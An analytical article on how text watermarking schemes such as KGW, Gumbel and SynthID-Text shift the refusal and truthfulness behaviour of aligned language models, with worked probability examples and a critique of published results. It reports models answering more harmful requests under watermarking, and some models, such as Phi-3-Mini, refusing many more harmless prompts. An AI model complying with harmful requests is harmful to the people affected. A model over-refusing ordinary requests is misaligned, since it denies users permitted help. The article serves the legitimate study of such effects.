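# How text watermarking changes truthfulness, refusals and helpfulness in aligned language models

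## How text watermarks and alignment training each act on a model's choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a detection program with the right key can find it, which gives strong evidence of which model wrote the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the watermark influences which token comes next.

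Such watermarks are now in commercial use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described SynthID-Text, which Google applies to its Gemini chatbot's answers. Anthropic has since announced a scheme based on SynthID for its Claude models, apparently to comply with EU rules, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026). Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the ancestor of both schemes at OpenAI in 2022.

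After a model's first training on large amounts of text, developers train it further to be helpful, truthful and unwilling to assist with harm. The result is called an aligned model. Whether it refuses a request for malware or gets a date right also depends on which tokens it produces. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, reported that watermarks shift this behaviour in seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, found more factual errors under six different watermarks.

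### Choosing the next token

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide the production of a text into training, logits generation and token sampling. Training happens beforehand and sets the model's parameters. The other two steps repeat for every token. The model reads the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities:

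p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

A program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

Developers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the program draws a token, usually by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and just under 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Verma and colleagues ran most of their tests at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged, and they put typical deployments nearer 0.7. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens by keeping only the k most likely ones (top-k) or the smallest set that covers a given share of the probability (top-p).

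Each token, once drawn, becomes part of the text that the model reads at the next step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of conditional probabilities,

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) · …

so a different token near the start changes every later factor. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a model that should report a meeting on May 12. If it happens to write "session" where it would otherwise have written "meeting", the sentence is just as fluent, but the model now computes the date from a slightly different text, and "May 21" may overtake "May 12".

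Refusals depend even more visibly on early tokens. They tend to open with set phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even a model with no safety training is likely to continue safely once its answer begins with such a phrase. It also reports that the token probabilities of aligned Llama and Gemma models differ from those of their unaligned versions much more in the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had, in effect, mostly changed how answers begin. This need not hold for every model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens well into the answer. At positions 20 to 100, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 under standard preference training to 9.0. But where safety training mostly changes how answers begin, the first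 few sampled tokens decide whether the user gets a refusal, and a watermark may influence those tokens like any others.

### The KGW watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that most later work uses as a reference point, usually under the name KGW. It intervenes between the logits and the softmax. At each position:

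1. The model computes its logits in the ordinary way.
2. A program hashes the previous h tokens, usually together with a secret key. A hash is a function that turns its input into a scrambled-looking number, always the same number for the same input. The original version used one previous token; *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) treats h as a setting.
3. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
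4. The program adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token.

The preceding tokens are different at the next position, so the split changes, and a word that was green may now be red.

The softmax exponentiates logits, so adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 for the common setting δ = 2. Suppose that only the second of the three tokens from before, which had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, is green. The bonus changes the probabilities to 26%, 71% and 3.5%, making the second token the most likely. If the first token had started with a logit of 10 instead of 2, the same bonus would have lowered its probability only from 99.98% to 99.90%.

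The watermark acts mainly where the model has several plausible continuations, meaning the distribution has high entropy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed it that way. They first considered a "hard" version that bans red tokens outright, but rejected it because "Obama" would sometimes be red after "Barack", and the model would be unable to write the name.

Detection requires the key and the text, and no access to the model. The detector repeats the hashing at each position, rebuilds the green list and checks whether the token there is green. Someone who wrote without knowledge of the lists should hit green about a fraction γ of the time. If |s| is the number of green tokens among T, the detector computes

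z = (|s| − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. Say a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25, and 80 tokens are green. Chance predicts 50. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 200), or about 6.1, so z = 30/6.1 ≈ 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a watermark when z exceeds 4, which should happen to unmarked text about three times in 100,000, and this text passes easily. A text of 50 tokens with the same 40% share of green would reach only z ≈ 2.4. Length matters a great deal.

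With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 on OPT-1.3B, a small model by current standards, the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token texts at that threshold. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model was repeating memorised text and there were no plausible alternative tokens for the bonus to promote.

### The Gumbel watermark and SynthID-Text

Aaronson's scheme leaves the logits alone and changes the draw. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes it as replacing some of the entropy in a model's output with the output of a pseudorandom function, one whose values look random to anyone without the key. An ordinary program would use fresh random numbers to pick the next token. Here it hashes the key with the last few tokens and derives from the result a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest value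 of

log p − log(−log r)

where p is the token's probability. The second part follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, hence the name. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the rule always selects the same token as a simpler one: take the largest r^(1/p).

As an example of the simpler form, let token A have probability 0.7 and token B 0.3. If the key gives A the number 0.5 and B the number 0.9, A scores 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and B scores 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so B wins even though it is less probable. If the key gives A 0.8 and B 0.6, A wins by 0.73 to 0.18. Over many random keys, A wins exactly 70% of the time. *TextSeal* (2026) proves this by treating −ln(r)/p, where r is a token's number and p its probability, as a waiting time that ends at rate p. The rule picks the token with the shortest wait, and each token's chance of having the shortest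 wait equals its share of the total rate, which is p. The literature therefore calls the scheme distortion-free, meaning that its output distribution, averaged over keys, equals that of the unwatermarked model.

For any single key, though, the response to a given prompt is deterministic, as *MirrorMark* (2026) states. The same prompt gives the same probabilities and the same hash, and therefore the same values of r and the same first token. The second token then has the same text before it, so it is also the same, as is every later token. Asking again yields the identical answer, which is an obstacle for any remedy that needs several answers to choose from.

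To detect the mark, a program recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −log(1 − r). The tokens chosen in marked text tend to have high r, which makes this term large. An r of 0.9 contributes 2.3, while an r of 0.5 contributes 0.7. In unmarked text the terms average 1, so 200 tokens should total about 200. A total above roughly 234 would occur by chance only 1% of the time. A token with a probability near 1 is chosen whatever its r, so it adds no evidence.

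SynthID-Text replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament. In Dathathri and colleagues' example, the program draws eight candidate tokens from the model's distribution, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. A hash of the key and the last four tokens assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher value wins each pair, and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners compete under a second keyed assignment and the remaining two under a third, and the final winner becomes the next token. The experiments generally used 30 rounds. The detector averages the keyed values over all tokens and rounds, and watermarked text should average higher than chance. With two competitors per match, the scheme preserves each token's probability on average over the random seeds, as Aaronson's does. Using more than two makes detection easier but shifts the probabilities. The tournament runs only after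 any temperature, top-k or top-p settings have been applied.

### Comparing watermarks at the same detection rate

A KGW bonus of 2 and a 30-round tournament have no common unit, so researchers compare watermark strength by how easily a detector finds the signal. They first set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags a fixed share of unmarked texts, often 1%. This share is the false-positive rate. They then measure the true-positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts the detector catches. For the 200-token KGW text above, a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a z of about 2.33, or 65 green tokens, while the stricter threshold of 4 requires 75. A larger δ produces more green tokens and so more detections at either threshold.

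A watermark that seems not to affect a model's behaviour may simply be too weak to detect. To avoid this problem, Ye and colleagues tune each watermark in their main tests of remedies until the detector catches 90% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Verma and colleagues instead report the error rates that their settings produced. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KGW detector flagged 5.9% of unmarked texts and missed 6.5% of marked ones. On the smaller Phi-3-Mini, both rates were about 10%. The Gumbel detector missed fewer marked texts, 2.5% on Llama and 3.9% on Phi-3-Mini, so their results may not compare KGW and Gumbel at equal strength.

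### Alignment training as a change in probabilities

In the standard method for aligning a model, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer to a given prompt with a single number. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

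The scores get their meaning from a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means that A should win about 88% of comparisons. Only differences count; a score of 3 says nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted preferences fit the recorded ones as well as possible. Verma and colleagues also use reward models after all training is over, to score finished watermarked answers.

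When developers train the language model against these scores, they usually add a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. If π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before training and β the weight of the penalty, the best new probability is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

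Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows that alignment makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, while mostly leaving the bad ones possible. With β = 1, if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, alignment multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 7.4.

That is the same factor that KGW gives a green token at δ = 2. Both methods multiply odds by an exponential, but the reward applies to a whole answer and the bonus to a single token, so equal numbers do not mean equal effects. The exponent in alignment training also depends on a judgement of how good the answer is, whereas KGW uses a hash to choose which tokens get the bonus.

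### The central problem

The KGW program adds its bonus to the logits after alignment training has shaped them, and no later step checks whether the chosen token still serves the purpose of that training. Verma and colleagues call this the orthogonality problem. When a user asks for something dangerous, words that belong in a refusal, such as "report" or "authorities", may fall on the red list while "explosive" and "ingredients" fall on the green one. The program splits the words using a hash of the preceding tokens, so the meaning of those tokens doesn't affect the split. Ye and colleagues make the same point about facts, noting that the correct date is no more likely to be on the green list than a wrong one.

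To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" the other 10%, and that δ = 2. If both openings have the same colour, these rates stay the same. If the refusal is red and "Sure" is green, refusals drop to 55%. With the colours reversed, they rise to 98.5%. A model that normally refuses 99.9% of the time would still refuse 99.3% of the time with the refusal red and "Sure" green, but its rate of compliance would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 136. A real vocabulary offers many ways to open a refusal, some green and some red, which would make these changes smaller.

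Aaronson thinks the worry about quality is largely mistaken. He argues that nearly every output was already one sample from a huge number of possibilities, "all of them about equally good", so a watermark can steer among them without making the output worse for the user. When a commenter joked that a watermarked model would write "2+2=5", he replied that the token after the equals sign has almost no entropy and that watermarks act only where there is some. This seems right for most prose. It is harder to accept when the possibilities include both a refusal and a set of instructions, because those are not equally good, and a model that gives both a substantial probability has plenty of entropy at that point. An unwatermarked model would sometimes produce the worse one too, so the question is whether the watermark makes that more frequent. Here Aaronson's argument applies much better to his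 own scheme than to KGW, whose bonus changes the token probabilities.

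## Distortion: whether a watermark changes behaviour on average

Aaronson's Gumbel watermark and SynthID-Text have both been proven to leave the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over keys. If these proofs cover everything users meet in practice, neither scheme can make a model refuse less often or get more facts wrong, and only KGW and related schemes need to be checked for these effects. But Verma and colleagues report worse behaviour under the Gumbel watermark too, and Ye and colleagues report more factual errors under both Gumbel and a SynthID-style scheme. Either the proofs cover less than they appear to, or the experiments tested something other than the watermarks in the proofs, and there is some reason to suspect both.

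### Distortion-free and undetectable

Verma and colleagues use a definition that they credit to Kuditipudi et al. (2024), who set out a watermark of this kind in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermarks for Language Models*. A watermark is distortion-free if, for every prompt x and every possible answer y,

E_ξ[P(y | x, ξ)] = P_model(y | x)

Here ξ is the key, P(y | x, ξ) is the probability that the watermarked program gives answer y under that key, and E_ξ is the average over all the keys the developer might have drawn. With the Gumbel watermark, P(y | x, ξ) is always 0 or 1. If the unwatermarked model gives an answer 3% of the time, 3% of keys produce that answer every time and the other 97% never do.

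The equation applies to one answer at a time, so it still holds when a Gumbel-watermarked model repeats itself word for word under one key, even though anyone who asks the same question twice can notice the repetition. A stronger property, undetectability, rules this out. A watermark is undetectable if no program that runs in reasonable time can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key, even after asking many questions and choosing each one based on earlier answers.

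The difference between the two properties matters for alignment. Counting refusals over 10,000 prompts is a quick way to tell two models apart, so a watermark that noticeably changed the refusal rate would not be undetectable. Undetectability is therefore a guarantee about the deployed system with the key it actually uses, whereas distortion-freeness is a guarantee only about the average over all the keys the developer might have used.

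*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) introduced the stronger standard. Its scheme meets that standard by leaving the start of each answer unwatermarked. The program samples normally until the text contains so much randomness that another answer is unlikely to share it, then uses that text to seed the watermark. If safety training mostly shapes the opening words, whether the answer is a refusal would usually be settled before the watermark begins.

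### Why a distortion-free watermark should leave refusals alone

Let R(x, y) be 1 if answer y to prompt x is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The refusal rate on x is the sum of P(y | x, ξ) · R(x, y) over all possible answers. This is a plain weighted sum, so averaging it over keys only averages the probabilities inside it:

E_ξ[Σ_y P(y | x, ξ) · R(x, y)] = Σ_y P_model(y | x) · R(x, y)

The right-hand side is the unwatermarked model's refusal rate. The same step works for truthfulness, with R marking true answers, and for the average score from a reward model. It works however strongly an early token changes later ones, because the definition covers whole answers and P_model(y | x) already includes those effects.

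I can find no gap in that derivation's logic, but in practice its result depends on two conditions it doesn't establish. The program has to sample in the way the proof assumes, and users have to see something close to the average over keys.

The best evidence that these conditions can hold in a real product is a live test on Gemini, described in the SynthID-Text paper by Dathathri and colleagues. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates over nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Neither rate differed significantly. Unlike the proof, this test covered the actual software with whatever keys Google was using.

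The result is strong evidence about ordinary helpfulness but weak evidence about refusals, because harmful requests make up a small part of the traffic. Suppose one query in 1,000 is harmful and the watermark turns every refusal among them into compliance. At most 0.1% of answers would change, most users would not rate them, and someone who asked for malware and got it might well press thumbs-up. Ratings are also a poor guide to factual accuracy, since a user who doesn't know the right date has no reason to mark down a wrong one.

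### A refusal at odds of nine to one

Return to the model that opens with a refusal token 90% of the time and a compliance token otherwise. If only one of the two is green, KGW at δ = 2 moves the refusal rate to 55% or 98.5%. At γ = 0.25, each of these happens for 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%, of green lists. In the remaining 62.5% both tokens have the same colour and nothing changes. The average is

0.1875 × 0.549 + 0.1875 × 0.985 + 0.625 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85

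so compliance rises from 10% to 15%, although the hash has no preference for either token. A probability of 0.9 simply has more room to fall than to rise.

The direction of the shift depends on how the model spreads its probability. If the refusal probability is still on one token but the 10% for compliance is spread thinly over many, about a quarter of that 10% is green at every step, and average refusal falls further, to about 0.82. If many tokens share the 90% and compliance is on one token, average refusal rises slightly, to 0.91. If both are spread thinly, it stays at 0.9. Since refusals tend to open with a few set phrases, this arithmetic suggests that KGW should weaken a strong refusal more often than it strengthens one, though the opposite could hold for a model with unusually varied refusals.

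The standard Gumbel watermark keeps the average refusal probability at exactly 0.9. SynthID-Text does too, as a single round of its tournament shows. The program draws two candidate tokens. Both are refusals 81% of the time, both are compliance 1% of the time, and the other 18% of draws are mixed. If the key gives the refusal token a 1 and the compliance token a 0, refusal wins every mixed pair and its probability rises to 0.99. If the values are reversed, its probability falls to 0.81. If the values are equal, the program picks the winner at random and the probability stays at 0.9. The two unequal cases are equally likely, so the average over keys is still 0.9.

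Preserving the model's output distribution exactly makes a watermark harder to detect, because the signal can come only from randomness the model already had, and the developer can't strengthen it by increasing a bonus for certain tokens. Kuditipudi et al. tested their watermark on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model whose answers have fairly low entropy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected only about 25% of its responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

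Verma and colleagues also built a modified Gumbel sampler, which can give several different answers to the same prompt but is not distortion-free. Instead of taking the token with the largest total of log-probability and keyed noise G, it turns the totals back into probabilities,

q_i = p_i · exp(G_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(G_j)

and draws a token at random from q. Drawing from q is equivalent to adding a second, unkeyed helping of Gumbel noise and then taking the largest total, so each choice contains twice as many random terms as it should.

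More noise makes the sampler more likely to pick the less likely token. In the nine-to-one example, Verma and colleagues calculate an average refusal probability of about 0.816. An unwatermarked model would give 0.812 if its temperature were raised from 1 to 1.5, so the modified sampler has much the same effect at this step as that increase.

They point out that the sampler keeps tokens in the same order of likelihood and that, with two tokens, it changes each probability by at most about 8 percentage points. For safety, the relative change can matter more than the absolute change. By the same formula, a compliance token at 10% becomes 1.8 times as likely, one at 1% becomes 3.7 times as likely, and one at 0.1% becomes almost six times as likely.

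| Sampler | Average refusal rate, if the model alone refuses 90% of the time | Average compliance rate, if the model alone complies 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 90% | 0.10% |
| KGW, δ = 2, γ = 0.25 | 85% | 0.20% |
| Standard Gumbel | 90% | 0.10% |
| Modified Gumbel | 82% | 0.59% |

### One key and many conversations

All these figures are averages over keys, but a deployed system may use only a few keys. Verma and colleagues say that developers of distortion-free watermarks must rotate keys carefully to keep outputs varied. Kuditipudi et al. guarantee an unchanged distribution only up to a maximum generation budget. The way these schemes work suggests that key reuse could matter more for refusals than for most other behaviour, though this is an inference rather than a reported experimental result.

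Chat systems format each conversation with a template that always ends in the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. In Llama 3 models, there are four of these tokens. A watermark that hashes the previous four tokens or fewer would therefore compute the same hash before the first token of every answer, so under one key, every answer would begin with the same green list or the same Gumbel noise. Answers that open with the same words, as refusals often do, would keep getting the same lists or noise until their wording differs.

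For the Gumbel watermark the consequence is easy to work out. Let r_A be the keyed number of the refusal token and r_B that of the compliance token. The refusal wins whenever its probability exceeds

t = log r_A / (log r_A + log r_B)

and over random keys t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing a key thus amounts to choosing a threshold, and the model then refuses every prompt above it and complies with every prompt below it. If r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 0.97, t is about 0.96. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.9 now gets compliance at that step every time, while one at 0.99 still gets a refusal. One key in ten has a threshold above 0.9.

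Suppose a set of harmful prompts has three equal groups, with refusal probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6. The unwatermarked model refuses 83% of them. With a key that gives t = 0.96, the watermarked model refuses 33%, and with t = 0.5 it refuses all of them. With t = 0.1, it would also refuse every harmless prompt that had a refusal probability of 0.2. The average refusal rate over all keys matches the unwatermarked model's, but users of a single-key system see only the behaviour that key produces. Real models have more than two possible openings, and the best openings differ between prompts, so the threshold would be less sharp but might not disappear.

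Under a single key, the Gumbel watermark could stray further from the correct refusal rate than KGW. In the nine-to-one example, its refusal rate at the first token is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation over keys of 0.30 around the correct 0.9. KGW's rate is 0.55, 0.9 or 0.985, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 around 0.85. SynthID-Text's rate, after 30 two-way rounds, would have a standard deviation of at least 0.23. Rotating among K keys divides these standard deviations by √K but leaves KGW's average about 0.05 too low. By this arithmetic, Gumbel is more accurate than KGW only with about 28 or more keys.

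More keys make detection harder. If the key used for a text is unknown, the detector has to test every key, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% with 100 keys means limiting the rate for each key to about 0.01%. For a 200-token KGW text at γ = 0.25, that raises the detection threshold from 65 green tokens to 73.

The scheme of Kuditipudi et al. avoids the shared first token differently. It takes its noise from a long secret list of random numbers instead of a hash of the preceding text, and it can start each answer at a random place in the list. With 256 starting places, the standard deviation in the example would fall from 0.30 to about 0.02, but the detector would have to search over the starting places.

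Repetition can also distort a single answer. Suppose a model writes ten fair coin tosses, each on its own line after "Toss:". If the hash covers only the tokens in "Toss:", the Gumbel noise is identical on every line, so the model writes ten heads or ten tails. An unwatermarked model would do this about 0.2% of the time. Each toss still has the right probability on its own, but the whole answer does not, so the scheme is no longer distortion-free in the sense defined above.

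Dathathri and colleagues guard against this with repeated-context masking. If the last few tokens have already occurred in the answer, the program leaves the next token unwatermarked and draws it with fresh randomness. The basic version checks only the current answer, so it would not detect that the first token's context also occurred in everyone else's conversation. They describe an extension that also checks contexts from earlier answers. A simpler measure would be to leave the first several tokens of each answer unwatermarked, which should make the watermark only slightly harder to detect in a text of a few hundred tokens.

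### What could explain the losses under Gumbel

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the Gumbel watermark is distortion-free. They explain its losses by saying that it constrains the randomness of sampling and so alters the path each answer takes. Altered paths alone can't explain a change in an average. Rerunning an unwatermarked model with new random numbers also alters the path of nearly every answer, but its refusal rate changes only by chance. For the average to get worse, the altered paths would have to be worse on the whole, and with a distortion-free watermark they are not, over many keys.

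The account by Ye and colleagues has the same difficulty. They argue that a watermark can preserve the distribution and still lead to a factual error in a particular answer. That is true, but an unwatermarked model sometimes makes the same error, and its ordinary error rate already includes it. They define a watermarking hallucination as a case where the unwatermarked answer is correct and the watermarked one is wrong. Two independent runs of an unwatermarked model that is right 90% of the time would fit this description in 9% of pairs. Their main measure corrects for this by subtracting the cases where only the watermarked answer is right, which would also come to 9% in this example. With a truly distortion-free sampler and enough keys, the difference should be about zero, so the net losses they report still need an explanation.

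The modified sampler is one possible explanation. Verma and colleagues must have used it, or something like it, wherever they chose among several Gumbel answers. They describe the single-answer losses as arising under the distortion-free scheme, which suggests they used the standard sampler there, but they don't specify the sampler for each experiment. Their detection results don't show which sampler they used for single answers. On Llama, the Gumbel detector missed 2.5% of single answers and 3.3% of answers picked from two, a difference of about eight texts in 1,024, which chance could easily produce.

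The formula changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version draws each token with probability proportional to r^(1/p), while the later one uses p · exp(G). Both rules rank the tokens identically, but drawing at random from the scores distorts average behaviour by different amounts. In the nine-to-one example, average refusal is about 0.874 under the earlier rule and 0.816 under the later one.

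Key reuse is the other possible explanation. Verma and colleagues do not report how many preceding tokens their hash covered or how many keys they used. With one key and a short hash, the thresholds worked out above would apply to thousands of test prompts, and a larger test set would not average out the effect. Each model family has its own template and token numbering, so the same key could make one model stricter and another more lenient. That would fit the mixed pattern of refusals they found, although a distorted sampler could produce one too.

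Verma and colleagues found appreciable losses only above a temperature of about 0.6, which fits both explanations because either effect would shrink as the temperature fell. If the odds of refusal are nine to one at a temperature of 1, they rise to 81 to one at 0.5. One key in 82 would then flip the refusal instead of one in ten, and the modified sampler would lower the refusal rate by about 3 percentage points instead of 8.

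A fairly small experiment could distinguish these explanations. It would run the standard Gumbel sampler on the same prompts under, say, 20 different keys, and compare the results with 20 unwatermarked runs using different random seeds. If key reuse is the cause, the watermarked refusal rates should vary much more than the unwatermarked ones, but around the same average. If the average shifts, the sampler does not meet the proof's assumptions.

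## Refusals: harmful requests answered and harmless ones declined

Verma and colleagues found that watermarks caused what they call guard attenuation in some models, which answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Other models showed guard amplification, refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Overrefusal, the refusal of a harmless request, usually happens because the request resembles a harmful one. For instance, a model might decline to explain "how to kill a Python process", although the user only wants to stop a program.

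A model that refused every request would never give an unsafe answer, but it would be useless, so a fall in unsafe answers doesn't show on its own that a model has become safer. If a model refuses requests that seem dangerous beyond some threshold, a watermark that lowers the threshold would reduce unsafe answers but also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect. A watermark could also leave the threshold unchanged but make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would increase both kinds of error. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to test the same model on both harmful and harmless requests.

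### Results for four models

Verma and colleagues used 3,819 harmful prompts from existing collections: 1,600 from SAP200, 520 from AdvBench, 699 from BeaverTails, and 500 each from ALERT and its adversarial version. SAP200 and the adversarial part of ALERT supply 55% of the total. Both consist of prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, so the results describe models under attack at least as much as models facing blunt requests. The harmless set has 680 prompts that look harmful but aren't, 500 from OR-Bench and 180 from XSTest.

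A language model was instructed to label each answer to a harmful prompt safe or unsafe and to list the categories that an unsafe answer violated, following the risk taxonomy of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. In one worked example in the instructions, a refusal to explain how to steal from a cash machine is labeled "safe". Any refusal of a harmful prompt therefore counts as a safe answer, even if the model would have refused almost anything.

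The four main models were Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all at a temperature of 1.0. Each change below is relative to the same model without a watermark.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Overrefusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Fewer | +14.2% (KGW), +43.5% (Gumbel) |
| Qwen2-7B | +1.2% (KGW), +3.9% (Gumbel) | −7.0% (KGW), −9.1% (Gumbel) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More | Stable (0.4%) |
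| Mistral-7B | More | Stable (0.4%) |

With watermarking, Phi-3-Mini answered fewer harmful requests but declined more harmless ones. The better explanation is that it became more reluctant to answer anything, and Verma and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Qwen2-7B answered more harmful requests and declined fewer harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B don't quite fit the paper's description of guard attenuation, in which a model becomes more helpful as it becomes less safe. They became less safe without becoming more helpful, perhaps because they already declined so few harmless requests that they had little room to improve.

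The paper doesn't state whether these percentages are percentage-point changes or changes relative to the unwatermarked rate. If Phi-3-Mini refused 100 harmless prompts without a watermark, a relative rise of 14.2% would mean about 14 more refusals, but a rise of 14.2 percentage points would mean about 97 more.

The published changes seem much more likely to be percentage points. Changes of 97, 296, 48 and 62 out of 680 prompts come to 14.26%, 43.53%, 7.06% and 9.12%, which match the published numbers if the second decimal was dropped instead of rounded. An appendix also puts Phi-3-Mini's "baseline overrefusal" at about 100, close to the 97 calculated here. The term apparently means the extra refusals that KGW caused before any remedy. On this reading, the Gumbel watermark made Phi-3-Mini refuse nearly 300 more of the 680 harmless prompts, and Qwen2-7B gave about 46 more unsafe answers under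 KGW and 149 more under Gumbel, out of 3,819.

The changes varied by type of harm. Under KGW, the number of answers that the judge classed as economic harm rose by up to 200, and the number about malware rose by 75 in some models. One answer can violate several categories, so the sum of these counts isn't the number of unsafe answers.

The paper also prints five pairs of answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without a KGW watermark at δ = 2 and γ = 0.25. In one of the milder pairs, the user asks for insults for someone with wide feet. The unwatermarked model declines and offers to help with something else. The watermarked model begins "You poor, ignorant, foolish thing" and suggests the nickname "Sneakers Legs". Verma and colleagues picked the pairs to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often failures happen. In all five, though, the two answers differ from the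 first word, which is consistent with the idea that the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest of it.

### How much refusals vary without a watermark

A difference between one watermarked answer and one unwatermarked answer doesn't show that the watermark caused it, because an unwatermarked model can also refuse a request on one run and accept it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It tested 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels in different runs.

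Single runs were less reliable at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time when the model always chose its most likely token, but only 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, which Verma and colleagues used in their main tests. *The Instability of Safety* therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures, where even three samples reach only about 95% agreement.

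These figures give a rough idea of how much chance could contribute to the watermark results. If Qwen2-7B is as variable as Llama 3.1 8B, and each prompt's answer varies independently, the difference in unsafe answers between two unwatermarked runs over 3,819 prompts would have a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 25. The 149 extra unsafe answers under Gumbel are far more than this variation would be likely to produce. The 46 extra under KGW are only about two standard deviations from zero, which is weak evidence of an effect given how many models, watermarks and measures the paper compares.

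For the harmless prompts, a rough upper limit on random variation comes from assuming that the model has an independent 50% chance of refusing each one. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Phi-3-Mini's increases of 14.2 and 43.5 points are much too large to come from random variation, and Qwen2-7B's decreases of 7.0 and 9.1 points are unlikely to come from it either.

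Both calculations cover only random variation between runs. They leave out variation from the choice of watermark key, and a larger test set would not average that out.

### Larger models

Verma and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B. According to the paper's text, Qwen2.5-14B became overly cautious under KGW, while the other two models gave more unsafe answers under both KGW and Gumbel. KGW mostly affected answers about malware and economic harm, while Gumbel's effects were spread over more categories.

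According to the caption of the accompanying chart, however, both watermarks increased unsafe answers in all three models. Both accounts could be true if Qwen2.5-14B gave more unsafe answers and also refused more harmless requests. But in the text, the other two models show the "opposite phenomenon" to Qwen2.5-14B, so at least one account is probably wrong. The safer conclusion is that Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B became less safe and that Qwen2.5-14B's result under KGW is uncertain.

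A separate comparison uses Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under KGW but more under Gumbel, especially about malware and economic harm. They also refused fewer harmless requests under both watermarks. Under Gumbel, this drop in refusals alongside the rise in unsafe answers looks like guard attenuation.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious under KGW. Some statements in the appendix on model size may cover only the three smaller models, which could explain the conflict. The appendix lists the 14B model among those tested but in one place calls the 7B model the largest. The findings for Qwen2-7B also conflict. The main text reports more unsafe answers and fewer overrefusals under KGW, but an appendix on choosing the most fluent of several answers describes the model as safer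 and more prone to overrefuse under KGW. Choosing by fluency might have caused the difference, though the appendix attributes the change to watermarking.

Verma and colleagues' results show that models of up to 27 billion parameters can still change noticeably, but they don't support the stronger claim that model scale provides no protection. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to be less affected by KGW. We can infer little from these results about the far larger models that companies deploy, particularly since the trends for the two watermarks point in opposite directions.

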